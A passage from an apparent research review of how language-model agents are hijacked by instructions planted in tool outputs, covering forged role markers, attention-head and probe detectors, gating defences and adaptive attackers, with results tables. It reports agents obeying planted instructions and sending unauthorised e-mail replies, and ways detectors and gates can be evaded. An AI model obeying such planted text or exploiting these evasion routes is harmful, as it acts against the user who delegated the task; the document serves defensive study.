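| Model | Planted task, as a share of the user's rate | Planted in tool output | Real user asks |
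|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 22.0% | 34.8% |

A share near 100 per cent means the model gave the impostor about as much authority as the user. Claude Opus 5's share is above 100 per cent, but the difference is within the margin of error.

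These figures come from a setting that favours the attacker, because the team inserted the planted text without the changes that software often makes to quotation marks and line breaks. With AgentDojo's default format, the attack reached 86.6 per cent of the user's rate on GPT-5.4 but did not succeed on Claude Opus 5. With JSON, another common format, it reached 82.6 per cent on GPT-5.4 and 83.6 per cent on Claude Opus 5. The format of tool output can therefore affect whether the attack succeeds, but it does not reliably prevent it.

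### How training changes the cue

Edelman and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on artificial conversations to see how a model comes to rely on one cue or the other. User messages and tool outputs drew their tokens from different distributions, as did the replies to each. In pretraining, nine in ten conversations had no role markers, and the rest had markers made of ordinary tokens. Instruction tuning then introduced special tokens.

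At this point the models handled normal conversations and imitation markers well, but user-like tokens in a tool message fooled them. The position predicting the next token attended almost entirely to nearby content. After training to resist misleading content, the models did so and attended to the latest role name at the start of a message, but imitation markers now fooled them. They had learned to use structure but not to distinguish real markers from false ones.

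The study's most direct evidence about heads comes from tiny models. The attention patterns are averages over 64 training runs, and the team did not ablate any heads. The change in errors still matches the change in attention.

Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B gave a similar result. The table shows how often each version correctly identified the source of a snippet, using forms of attack that were not in its training:

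| Test | Original model | Trained against misleading wording | Trained against imitation markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading wording | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitations of other markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each kind of training solved the problem it was designed for and helped little or not at all with the other. A developer who tests only one kind of attack could easily mistake a narrow improvement for a general one.

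### Detecting a false role

The software running an agent always knows the true source of each message, so it can compare that source with the role a probe reads from the activations. Edelman and colleagues trained such probes on conversations with normal markers but random tokens as contents, so only structure could distinguish a tool's output from other messages. Their detector scores each token in a tool's output and raises an alarm if any token looks too much like a user's or assistant's.

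On Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, the new probes caught more than 99 per cent of attacks with no false alarms in the test data. They did better than probes trained on real attacks and the best of more than 100 versions of Ye and colleagues' probes. They differ from Ye and colleagues' probes mainly in having learned from whole conversations instead of single messages.

The test attacks ranged from those that used imitation markers to those that used only misleading wording. The probes succeeded across this range without having been trained on meaningful wording, which supports Ye and colleagues' view that style and structure affect shared directions.

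Asking the model who sent a passage was much less reliable than using the probes. Both models identified all the planted passages until the team added an instruction to give a false answer. Detection then fell to zero in Gemma and 25 per cent in Qwen, while the probes still caught every case. However, the probes detect only impersonation, and an agent may also obey an instruction that it correctly attributes to a tool. The main comparison left out attacks that failed in all eight attempts, and the team did not test attackers who try to fool the probes.

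### The same words in different places

Behaviour offers another way to test whether models distinguish sources. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Same Payload, Different Channel*, gave ten models the same malicious instruction in a user's message and in text from a tool. Their Safety Asymmetry Score is the difference between the attack success rates:

SAS = success rate through the tool channel − success rate through the user's message

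The plain score is misleading because the user-message condition offers no tools, and models comply more often when they have tools. The researchers therefore prefer a second version with the same tools in both conditions. In that version, seven of the ten models followed the instruction 26.5 to 48.0 percentage points less often when it came through the tool channel. Two showed no clear difference, and GPT-OSS 120B followed it 10.5 points more often. The average drop was 11.6 points for models whose developers advertise them for agent use and 35.8 points for general models.

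For most models, then, the source of an instruction clearly affects behaviour. Syed and Yasaei go further and conclude that models treat tool descriptions as instructions and tool outputs as data. They base this on success rates of 53.3 and 6.7 per cent respectively in agent models, and 46.0 and 16.7 per cent in general ones. But these figures come from different sets of cases, 50 for descriptions and 24 for outputs. Each case has a matched version in a user's message, and the reported scores imply how well those versions worked:

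| Models | Place in the tool channel | Success there | Implied success in a user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Tool description | 53.3% | 60.4% |
| Agent | Tool output | 6.7% | 26.1% |
| General | Tool description | 46.0% | 90.0% |
| General | Tool output | 16.7% | 43.4% |

Much of the gap arises because the instructions used for tool outputs were less effective wherever they appeared. In agent models, instructions in tool descriptions kept 88 per cent of the effect they had in the matched user messages, while those in tool outputs kept 26 per cent. In general models the figures were 51 and 38 per cent. Both differences support the researchers' conclusion, but the one in general models is modest.

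Placing an instruction in the system prompt can make a model less likely to follow it. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave eight models 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as to answer in JSON or in plain prose. They compared conflicts between the system prompt and the user with the same conflicts inside one user message. Placing an instruction in the system prompt made Gemma 4 31B follow it 45 points more often and Llama 3.1 8B 29 points less often. It made almost no difference in Gemma 3 27B, whose template has no separate system role and puts the system prompt into the user's turn, so the model had little to distinguish the two.

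Balp-Straffon and colleagues used a linear probe to predict whether Llama would follow the system prompt when another instruction conflicted with it. Llama did so in only 10 per cent of conflicts, but the probe predicted the outcome with a balanced accuracy of 0.97, compared with 0.80 for a prediction from the type of prompt alone. On a smaller set of conflicts, adding the average of four probe directions raised compliance with the system prompt from 13.2 to 53.0 per cent, while adding the direction that best separated the outcomes raised it only to 15.6 per cent. The study predicted the outcomes of conflicts rather than the author of a text, but with role probes too, a direction that predicts something accurately may have little influence on behaviour.

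### From activations to heads

Models therefore represent who wrote each part of the context, but they infer it partly from cues that an attacker can forge. Most of the evidence comes from the residual stream or from behaviour, and none of these studies identifies a head in a large model that tracks who wrote a passage. Patching has not identified one either. Syed and Yasaei copied the whole residual stream at the last token from malicious prompts into harmless ones, and the output changed to match the malicious prompts, most strongly when they copied late layers. Near the end of the network, that vector already contains most of the information that determines the output, so copying it would have this effect whichever heads had supplied the information.

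Das (2026), in *Inherited Heads*, studied attention heads in a similar task. Das played recordings of six speakers to three audio language models and asked what one speaker had talked about. The models described what the right speaker had said in only 6 to 16 per cent of trials. Das then ranked heads by how far their attention to the recording moved when the question named a different segment. When Das made the top 100 heads attend to a chosen speaker, the models described what that speaker had said in 90.7 to 99.0 per cent of trials. With heads chosen using text-only models, which read transcripts with numbered segments, the rate was 80.8 to 95.0 per cent, compared with 12.5 to 45.0 per cent for random heads.

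Language models evidently have heads that can pick out one labelled segment of text from several. The labels here were segment numbers, not chat roles. Forcing attention also shows what the heads can do more than what they normally do. In one model, ranking heads by how much attention they gave the right segment, instead of by how far their attention moved with the question, produced a top 100 that shared only four heads with the original list. The same approach might work on an agent's transcript, alternating questions about what a tool returned with questions about what the agent wrote.

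Role confusion makes it harder to find heads that track who wrote each part of the context. Suppose a head locates tool output using the directions that role probes read. If a researcher moves a passage from the model's own turn into a tool's reply, the passage will still sound like the model, and the head's attention may hardly change. The head would then seem to ignore the source of the text, although it depends on the model's mistaken estimate of that source. Recording the probe's score alongside the attention would distinguish such a head from one that ignores roles altogether.

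## Attention to instructions hidden in tool outputs

Researchers can easily find heads whose attention shifts when a passage contains a planted instruction, but they have not found a head in a large model that tracks who wrote a passage. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) named this shift in attention the distraction effect and built a detector based on it. The detector works very well on short prompts, but its original form does little better than chance on an agent benchmark.

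### The distraction effect

Hung and colleagues compared ordinary prompts, made up of an instruction and some data, with prompts whose data also contained a planted instruction. They measured Aₕ(I), the share of head h's attention from the last token of the prompt that goes to the original instruction I. In some heads of Llama 3 8B, this share fell sharply as attention shifted to the planted instruction. The kinds of attack that succeeded more often also reduced total attention to the original instruction more.

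The team did not need real attacks to find these heads. The instruction told the model to say a random word, and GPT-4 supplied 30 random sentences as data. For the attacked version, the team added a simple command to each sentence telling the model to say something else. Each head then received the score

score(h) = (μ_N − kσ_N) − (μ_A + kσ_A)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of Aₕ(I) over the normal prompts (N) and the attacked ones (A), and k is 4. Heads with a positive score are the "important heads". Suppose a head gives the instruction 60 per cent of its attention in normal prompts and 20 per cent in attacked ones, with standard deviations of 4 and 3 points. Its score is (60 − 16) − (20 + 12) = 12, so it qualifies. If its attention fell only to 40 per cent, the score would be −8 and it would not.

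To check a new input, the detector averages the instruction's share over the set H* of important heads and compares the result with a threshold t:

focus score = (1/|H*|) Σ Aₕ(I), over all heads h in H*; reject the input if the focus score is below t

The check requires almost no extra computation because the model already computes these attention weights. On two collections of attacks, the focus score separated attacked from normal inputs with a ROC AUC of 0.97 to 1.00 in five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters.

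A few heads show the effect most clearly, but it is visible even in the average of all heads. On the deepset collection, setting k = 4 kept 0.3 per cent of Llama 3's heads, or about three out of 1,024, and gave a ROC AUC of 0.986. Keeping a single head lowered the AUC to 0.869, and averaging over every head lowered it to 0.821. Most of the important heads are in the first few layers or the middle layers.

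It is less clear what the heads respond to. The deepset collection contains no original instructions, so the team supplied one in the same form they had used to select the heads. With Qwen2, they also tried other texts in its place. A string of random letters gave a ROC AUC of 0.967, and a statement about the day of the week gave 0.965. Neither text gives the model a task to abandon, so the heads probably detect that something in the data attracts attention, which need not mean that the model is abandoning the user's request.

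### The test in an agent

Hung and colleagues concluded that heads chosen on synthetic sentences work across datasets. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested this on agents with the same five model families. They used 51 cases from AgentDojo's banking and workplace-chat tasks and measured attention at the step where the agent reads the tool output containing the planted instruction. They treated the user's task as the instruction and the tool output as the data.

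They followed the released code of Attention Tracker, which differs from the published formula. It divides attention to the instruction by attention to the instruction and data together:

focusₕ = Aₕ(I) / (Aₕ(I) + Aₕ(D))

This excludes attention sinks outside both spans. They also fixed a coding error that added a second start-of-text token in some models and shifted the measured spans by one position.

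Their own detector, AttnDA, keeps the same measurements but replaces the selection of heads with a linear discriminant, a weighted sum over all heads:

g = Σ wₕ focusₕ, with wₕ ≈ (mean under attack − mean without) / (variance under attack + variance without)

A small constant keeps the weights from becoming too large. A head whose focus falls from 0.60 to 0.50 under attack, with a variance of 0.005 in each group, has a weight of −10. Another head whose focus rises from 0.30 to 0.40 with the same variances has a weight of +10. Attention Tracker would discard the second head however steady the rise, because it keeps only heads whose attention to the instruction falls.

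The table gives ROC AUCs averaged over the five models. In the first two columns of results, both methods learned from synthetic sentences like those of Hung and colleagues. In the last two, they learned from other cases in the same collection:

| Test cases | Attention Tracker, synthetic | AttnDA, synthetic | Attention Tracker, same collection | AttnDA, same collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (single prompts) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
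| LLMail-Inject (e-mails) | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent (tool outputs) | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo (agent tasks) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

The result for single prompts holds up, but on AgentDojo the original method is close to chance for most models. Its ROC AUC there ranged from 0.39 in Qwen2 to 0.83 in Gemma 2. Because ROC AUC covers every possible threshold, no threshold would have worked well for most of these models, including one carried over from other data.

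Choosing new heads on AgentDojo hardly helped Attention Tracker, while AttnDA reached 0.94 with the same training cases. The signs of AttnDA's weights suggest that this is because heads reacted differently on AgentDojo than on other datasets. In Qwen2, 41.7 per cent of heads attended more to the user's task when AgentDojo's tool output contained an attack, whereas almost every head that mattered on the deepset and e-mail collections attended less.

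Length may also contribute. The focus score is the request's share of a head's attention and is not adjusted for length, so a long tool output can lower it even without an attack. A head that spreads its attention evenly over a 30-token request and 30 tokens of data has a focus of 0.5. With 1,000 tokens of tool output, the same head has a focus of 0.03. Hung and colleagues found that longer data barely affected the score in Llama 3, but AgentDojo's inputs are much longer than those in the deepset collection.

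AttnDA's improvement depends on training with examples from the agent it is tested on. When trained on any of the other three collections, it had a ROC AUC of only 0.62 to 0.65 on AgentDojo. Averaged over all 12 pairings of different training and test collections, AttnDA scored 0.79 and Attention Tracker 0.75. A classifier on the residual stream scored 0.58, although it reached 0.91 on AgentDojo when trained there.

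Kawasaki and Lee suggest that agents rely on different heads, because AttnDA's weights for AgentDojo in Qwen2 had a cosine similarity of only 0.06 to 0.17 with its weights for the other collections. Yet the AgentDojo weights worked on those collections, with ROC AUCs of 0.81 to 0.86 in the same model. Many heads probably shift together, so quite different weights can detect the same change.

The high score on AgentDojo also rests on very little data. The researchers divided 51 cases between training and testing, and had to assign weights to Qwen2's 336 heads. The average of 0.94 has a 95 per cent interval of 0.84 to 1.00, which does not include the uncertainty from training on so few cases. When the researchers resampled the training cases, a quarter of the AgentDojo weights did not have a stable sign, so the reversed heads need to be confirmed on a larger set.

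### Planted or obeyed

Kawasaki and Lee counted a case as an attack if it contained a planted instruction, whether or not the model would have obeyed it. This may explain some of the failure on AgentDojo, because attention shifts less when a model ignores the attack. In Gupta and Tembey's comparison, Attention Tracker separated successful attacks from harmless prompts with a ROC AUC of 0.949 in Qwen3.6-35B and 0.887 in Gemma 4 26B. For attacks that the models ignored, the figures were 0.691 and 0.636.

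PIShield, a probe that reads the residual stream at the last prompt token, showed the opposite pattern, with a higher ROC AUC for ignored attacks (0.898 and 0.980) than for successful ones (0.637 and 0.821). Its developers trained this kind of probe to detect the presence of an attack, and a model that detects an attack may be more likely to resist it. Gupta and Tembey used prompts that clearly separated the task from the external content, so their favourable result for Attention Tracker may not hold in a long agent run.

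A detector can therefore raise a false alarm even when the attack is real. If an e-mail contains a planted command that the agent would have ignored, blocking the e-mail stops a task that would have gone well. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, measure this as the share of such harmless attacks that a defence rejects. Their system trains two linear probes on the ratio that Kawasaki and Lee use, calculated for every head. One predicts whether an attack is present and the other whether the model will obey it, and the system refuses only if both predictions are positive. A penalty in training pushes most of the probes' weights to zero, so each probe relies on a limited set of heads.

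Qin and colleagues report far fewer unnecessary refusals across six models, with almost perfect detection of planted instructions. The second probe adds a risk, because an attack gets through whenever the probe wrongly predicts that the model will resist.

### Finding the planted words

Rejecting a whole tool output also discards the information the user wanted. Rennervate, which Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025) present in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, is designed to remove only the planted instructions. For each token in the external text, it collects the attention from the first 32 tokens of the model's response, in every head and layer. It combines these values across the response tokens and then across the heads, using learned weights. A small network then labels the external token as planted or not. Rennervate smooths the labels over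 five neighbouring tokens and reports an injection if more than five tokens in a row are labelled as planted.

In Llama 3 8B, Rennervate classified 99.4 per cent of test cases correctly, and Attention Tracker 83.2 per cent. Rennervate wrongly flagged 0.8 per cent of clean texts and missed 0.4 per cent of attacks, compared with 14.0 and 19.5 per cent for Attention Tracker. The comparison favours Rennervate because it was trained on 100,000 examples of the same kinds of attack, while Attention Tracker used only its synthetic sentences.

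Rennervate lowered the attack success rate in Llama 3 from 60.8 to 0.2 per cent by removing the flagged tokens. A language model then compared answers based on the cleaned text with answers based on text that had never contained an attack. A win rate of 50 per cent for the cleaned text would mean no loss of quality. The rate was 43.6 to 46.8 per cent on the main dataset but only 1.9 to 16.6 per cent on a grammar-correction task, where one wrongly deleted word can spoil a correction and Rennervate sometimes left behind text from the planted task.

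The detector's accuracy also varied on new combinations of tasks. It was above 93 per cent in most cases, but in Llama 3 the detector missed 35.3 per cent of attacks that planted a sentiment-analysis task in a test about duplicate sentences. In another model, Dolly, a simpler way of combining the heads raised accuracy on familiar data from 97.9 to 99.5 per cent but lowered it on one new combination from 93.9 to 81.2 per cent.

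Kawasaki and Lee saw the same trade-off when they made AttnDA use correlations between heads in the same layer. In Qwen2, its ROC AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.98 on AgentDojo but fell from 0.84 to 0.26 on InjecAgent, which is worse than guessing. A pattern across heads that is very informative in one setting can therefore be misleading in another.

Rennervate has an advantage over detectors that stop at the end of the prompt because it also uses tokens from the model's response. In Dolly, accuracy on the main dataset rose from 80.9 per cent with one response token to 93.0 per cent with two and 98.2 per cent with sixteen. Much of the useful signal seems to appear only once the model begins to respond. An agent's software would therefore have to hold back a tool call until the check had finished. Zhong and colleagues tested single requests with attached data, so the detector's performance over a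 run with many calls is unknown.

### Instructions that help

Some instructions in tool outputs are legitimate. For example, a grammar checker may advise a writing agent to use the active voice, which is the kind of help the user wanted. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides tool outputs into three classes: those with an instruction that conflicts with the user's task, those with an instruction that supports it, and those with no instruction.

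AlignSentinel measures attention in a different place from the other detectors. It takes the attention from the tokens of the tool output, x, back to those of the user's request, s, and averages it separately for each head:

zₕ = (1 / |x||s|) Σ aₕ(i, j), over all tokens i in x and j in s

A small neural network assigns the resulting list of numbers, one per head, to one of the three classes. A second version processes each pair of tokens before averaging, so that averaging over a long output does not hide a short suspicious passage.

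The benchmark, created with GPT-4o, covers 80 tool-using agents, ten in each of eight fields such as coding and shopping. Each field's detector was trained on eight agents and tested on the other two. On Qwen3-8B, both versions of AlignSentinel had error rates of at most 1 per cent in every field. Attention Tracker wrongly flagged 8.6 per cent of harmless outputs on average and missed 14.5 per cent of harmful ones.

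False alarms at that rate would make a detector hard to use, because most tool outputs contain no attack. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 outputs and ten of them contain a harmful instruction. A detector with Attention Tracker's error rates would catch eight or nine of the ten but also flag about 85 harmless outputs, so only about one alarm in eleven would be genuine. Users who see so many false alarms may start to ignore the alarms or switch the detector off.

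The third class accounts for little of AlignSentinel's advantage. A two-class version, which merged the two harmless classes, wrongly flagged 0 to 4 per cent of harmless outputs, compared with 0 to 1 per cent for the three-class version. Most of the improvement over Attention Tracker must come from training on similar agents, including examples of helpful instructions, and from using all the heads.

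The benchmark also gives only weak evidence that AlignSentinel compares an instruction with the user's task. Jia and colleagues trained an ordinary text classifier on the same examples but showed it only the tool output, not the user's request. It made no errors in four of the eight fields, so the wording alone must have been enough to identify the harmful instructions in those fields. A harder test would pair the same instruction with two user requests, one that it supports and one that it conflicts with.

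AlignSentinel transferred to other data, though with more errors. On an existing benchmark of conflicting instructions in tool outputs, it wrongly flagged no harmless cases and missed at most 3 per cent of conflicts. On another collection, with Llama 3.1 8B, the simpler version wrongly flagged 15 per cent of harmless inputs and the version that processes pairs of tokens wrongly flagged 6 per cent.

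### Reading a signal and changing an action

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, used matched wording, which AlignSentinel's benchmark lacks. They placed the same command in prompts that asked the model either to carry it out or to treat it as data, for instance by summarising it, and varied whether the command was in quotation marks. A linear probe on the residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B distinguished the two roles with a ROC AUC of 0.924, even when the link between quotation marks and role was reversed between training and testing. A classifier given only features such as length and punctuation scored 0.508.

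The team then asked whether changing this signal would change what the model does. They took the direction d that separates the average activations for instructions and data. Next they paired requests that called for a weather tool with requests that called for a calculator. At the last token of the prompt, they copied only the part of the activation along d from one request into the other:

h′ = h + d dᵀ(h_other − h)

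In separate tests they copied the whole activation, or everything except the part along d. The table shows how often the model switched tools in 100 pairs:

| Layer (of 28) | Whole activation | Only the part along d | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 100% | 82% | 4% |
| 20 | 100% | 96% | 6% |
| 22 | 100% | 98% | 7% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that a model's activations distinguish instructions from data several layers before the point where editing that distinction affects the choice of tool. However, up to layer 16, copying the whole activation did not change the choice either, so the lack of effect is weak evidence about the role signal in particular. Later heads could presumably still read the original request at its own position. Both requests in a pair were also genuine user instructions and did not differ in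 role, so in the later layers the direction must carry information about the tool as well. The team acknowledges that the test measures sensitivity to a direction and does not isolate a difference in role.

In their AgentDojo tests, the role signal was related to whether attacks succeeded, but editing it did not prevent them. At layer 20, the role direction separated runs in which the agent obeyed the attack from runs in which it resisted, with a ROC AUC of 0.727. In a separate set of 240 runs, reducing the activation along that direction at the same layer left the attack success rate almost unchanged, at 33.8 per cent compared with 34.6. A random direction gave 34.2 per cent. A direction computed from obeyed and resisted attacks in the same workplace-chat setting lowered the rate to 21.2 per cent.

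The effect of the edit also depended on its position and layer. In another set of 96 runs, 84.4 per cent of attacks succeeded without any edit. Editing the planted text or the last token before the action reduced this to about 30 per cent, while editing a random token had almost no effect. In runs of three or more steps, editing only the last token left a success rate of 38.6 per cent at layer 20 but 84.1 per cent at layer 24. Across all 96 runs, the success rate at layer 24 was 32.3 per cent when the team edited the whole tool output and 54.2 per cent when they edited only the last token. One explanation is that heads in the last few layers attend to the tool output again and restore what the edit removed, but the team did not identify any such heads.

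These experiments edited the residual stream, so they do not show whether Attention Tracker's heads influence an agent. They do show why accurate detection cannot prove that influence. The heads may shift their attention because a command stands out, while other heads carry the information that makes the agent obey. Attacks fail when Rennervate deletes the words it flags, which shows that those words matter, but not that the heads used to find them do.

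Normal attention does not guarantee safety either. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted a false name into a model's activations. Heads that copy names kept attending to the true name in the prompt at least as strongly as before, but wrote the false one. This shows that a head's output can change completely while its attention appears normal, although the experiment did not involve planted text. An attacker might also influence the model through heads that the detector does not monitor, as MindGuard's developers warned.

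A detector built on selected heads can be useful if developers test it on the agent they plan to protect and on attacks designed to evade it. To show that those heads help cause the agent to obey planted instructions, researchers would have to block only those heads' attention to the planted text, then compare the attack success rate with the rate after doing the same to an equal number of random heads. None of these detector studies reports such a test. Defences that gate attention to untrusted text come closer, because they change which text the heads can attend to.

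## Limiting what each head reads from untrusted text

In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each attention head its own learned limit on how much it attends to untrusted text. Training reduced most heads' attention to tool outputs but increased it for a minority, making the study the most direct test so far of whether heads should differ in how they treat external text. The resulting defence, HoS, makes agents much harder to hijack, but it nearly halved the number of tasks an agent completed on one demanding benchmark.

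### A gate for each head

The software running the agent first labels every token as trusted, untrusted or template. In the usual setup, the system prompt, the user's messages and everything the model writes are trusted, and tool outputs are untrusted. The template label covers the chat template's markers and the first token, which is usually the attention sink.

Each head then has a number g for every pair of labels, one for the position that attends and one for the token it attends to. The head's new weight on token j is

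new weight on token j ∝ exp(scoreⱼ) · σ(g), with g chosen by the two labels

where σ(g), the gate, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a head gives 45 per cent of its attention to trusted tokens, 45 per cent to untrusted ones and 10 per cent to the template, and its gates are 1, 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.45, 0.045 and 0.09, which add up to 0.585. The softmax divides each by this total, which gives 77, 8 and 15 per cent.

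The same gates have much less effect on a head that attends almost entirely to the tool output. If 99 per cent of its attention is on the tool output and 1 per cent is on trusted tokens before gating, 91 per cent is still on the tool output afterwards. A head that fetches one number from a reply can therefore still do so, while a head that divides its attention between the user's request and a planted instruction shifts strongly towards the request.

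HoS leaves the model's own weights unchanged and trains one number per head for each of nine pairs of labels. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers with 64 heads each, so this comes to only 46,080 numbers. GPT-OSS 20B needs 18,432, including extra gates for its learned sink.

HoS cannot show whether heads should treat external tokens differently from the model's own. The model's own tokens share a label with the system prompt and the user's messages, so each head must gate all three in the same way. The shared label may also leave a loophole, because a planted instruction becomes trusted text if the model copies it into its reasoning.

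### Two rival defences

Shilov and colleagues compared HoS with SecAlign, which teaches a model to ignore planted instructions by adjusting its weights. They used the version that Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Meta-SecAlign*. Each training example contains a user's instruction and some data with an unrelated instruction planted in it. The good response y₊ does what the user asked, and the bad response y₋ obeys the planted instruction. The loss is

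loss = −log σ(β [log(p(y₊)/p₀(y₊)) − log(p(y₋)/p₀(y₋))])

where p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ the probability under the original model, and β a constant. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the good response more strongly than the original did. HoS uses the same loss and the same kind of examples, but SecAlign trains 349 million numbers in Llama.

This kind of training can teach a model to ignore whichever instruction comes last, even the user's. This happened when Chen and colleagues always planted the instruction at the end of the data, and the model completed only 15.5 per cent of AgentDojo tasks. Planting about half of the instructions at the beginning raised the completion rate to 84.5 per cent.

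The other rival, *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025), marks untrusted text before the first layer by rotating the starting vector of every data token by 90 degrees, which turns each pair of coordinates (x₁, x₂) into (−x₂, x₁). The same word therefore has one vector in an instruction and a different one in data. After ordinary fine-tuning, with no examples of attacks, the average attack success rate across six models fell from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent on one collection and from 45 to 36 per cent on another. When the team gave the planted words their unrotated vectors, the model followed them almost twice as often, so the rotation itself was protecting it.

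Zverev and colleagues tested the method only on single exchanges. It did badly in an agent when Shilov and colleagues tried several versions on GPT-OSS. The best version completed 9 of 95 AgentDojo tasks, and in most of the other tasks it never managed to call a tool. The rotation seems to be the cause, because with a lighter form of the same fine-tuning, the model completed 64.2 per cent of tasks without the rotation and 8.4 per cent with it. SecAlign is therefore the more informative comparison.

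### Attacks that adapt

To test HoS against an attacker who learns from experience, the team used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write planted instructions. They trained a separate attacker against each version of each model, and one against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, then tried every attacker on 100 new goals from InjecAgent. The table gives attack success rates:

| Attacker trained against | GPT-OSS | GPT-OSS with SecAlign | GPT-OSS with HoS | Llama | Llama with SecAlign | Llama with HoS |
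|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 95% | 27% | 5% | 99% | 4% | 0% |
| Model with SecAlign | 97% | 85% | 10% | 99% | 82% | 1% |
| Model with HoS | 89% | 46% | 3% | 72% | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 87% | 31% | 2% | 76% | 0% | 0% |

The attacker trained against HoS did worse against HoS than the attacker trained against SecAlign did. Only 3.2 per cent of its training attempts on GPT-OSS succeeded, compared with 80.2 per cent for the attacker trained against SecAlign, so it had few successes to learn from. The low success rates show that this training method rarely finds a working attack on HoS, but a better method might find them more often.

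Attackers with full access to a model's weights do much better. The team had an AI system refine an existing attack of this kind specifically against HoS, then ran it on all three versions of GPT-OSS. To succeed in half of 100 AgentDojo cases, the attack needed 2.6 to 2.7 times as much computation against HoS as against the other two versions. On InjecAgent, it needed 3.2 to 3.6 times as much. SecAlign provided almost no protection by this measure.

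Against Llama, the attack succeeded in 12 of 20 cases without a defence, 6 with SecAlign and 7 with HoS. Both defences helped, but 20 cases are too few to tell which is better.

HoS therefore makes these attacks harder but does not prevent them. Its gates can never close completely, because σ(g) is always above zero. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) presents a theorem about the limits of models that process trusted and untrusted text together. The theorem exempts designs that strictly prevent attention from carrying untrusted text into the computations that control behaviour, but HoS does not meet this condition.

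### The cost in completed tasks

HoS hardly affected question answering on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. With five worked examples before each question, Llama scored 56.3 per cent without a defence, 54.8 with HoS and 16.1 with SecAlign, which often answered one of the examples instead. However, HoS had little chance to lower the score because the team labelled the whole prompt as trusted, so the gates could only change the balance between ordinary text and template markers.

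A more demanding test used three-turn conversations in which each turn had its own task. When the second task came with untrusted data, SecAlign carried it out in only 43 per cent of cases. HoS stayed close to the undefended model, which carried out at least 97 per cent.

The results for agents are more mixed. The table shows how often Llama completed its task when there was no attack, and how often attacks succeeded. WASP is a benchmark for agents that browse the web:

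| Benchmark | Measure | No defence | SecAlign | HoS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Tasks completed | 53.7% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded | 23.1% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| WASP | Tasks completed | 66.5% | 62.7% | 62.2% |
| WASP | Attacks that succeeded | 7.6% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| AgentDyn | Tasks completed | 33.7% | 41.7% | 18.3% |
| AgentDyn | Attacks that succeeded | 18.5% | 5.4% | 1.4% |

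The large loss on AgentDyn may come from the design of its tasks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes 60 tasks that an agent can complete only by following a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a prompt on a checkout page to log in first. Gates that weaken planted instructions could also weaken the helpful ones.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because SecAlign learned from similar examples and completed more tasks than the undefended model. SecAlign also let more attacks through, so it may follow more outside instructions of both kinds. Alternatively, the gates may make it harder for Llama to read facts from long tool outputs. The baseline is uncertain too. In Li and colleagues' own tests, undefended Llama completed 10 per cent of the tasks and SecAlign 55 per cent.

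Developers can choose a milder version. Shilov and colleagues trained the gates for GPT-OSS at four learning rates. On AgentDyn, the mildest of the four versions lowered completed tasks from 58.3 to 55.0 per cent and successful attacks from 38.2 to 8.9 per cent. The strongest lowered completed tasks to 41.7 per cent and successful attacks to 0.9 per cent.

This kind of defence does not suit tasks in which an agent may have to follow instructions on a website, such as installing a software package. HoS also relies on the software to label sources correctly as trusted or untrusted. For WASP, the team labelled fixed parts of a page, such as buttons, as trusted and anything that users could write as untrusted. This works only when the software can determine who can edit each part of the page.

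Even correct labels may not tell an agent what to do. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an e-mail that requests a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. Whether the agent should act depends on whether that statement is true, and if it is, ignoring it would be wrong.

They also tested Llama 3.3 70B on e-mails that invited an automatic reply when the user had asked only for a summary. The undefended model sent a reply in about half of cases, and the model trained with SecAlign did so in 85 to 88 per cent. Training a model to ignore planted instructions therefore does not necessarily teach it the limits of what the user has authorised. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that any fixed rule will either let some attacks through or block some legitimate requests. They did not test HoS.

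### Heads that turn towards untrusted text

For each head, Shilov and colleagues measured how far the gates shift attention from untrusted to trusted text when the attending position is itself trusted:

Δ = log σ(g for trusted text) − log σ(g for untrusted text)

Gates of 1 and 0.1 give a Δ of 2.3. A negative Δ means the head attends relatively more to untrusted text than before. In both models, Δ was positive for most heads and negative for a minority. The largest shifts in both directions were in layers 15 to 40 and 70 to 80 in Llama, but were spread more evenly in GPT-OSS. The team suggests that this difference may reflect the models' designs, since GPT-OSS alternates between layers that attend only to nearby text and layers that attend to all of it.

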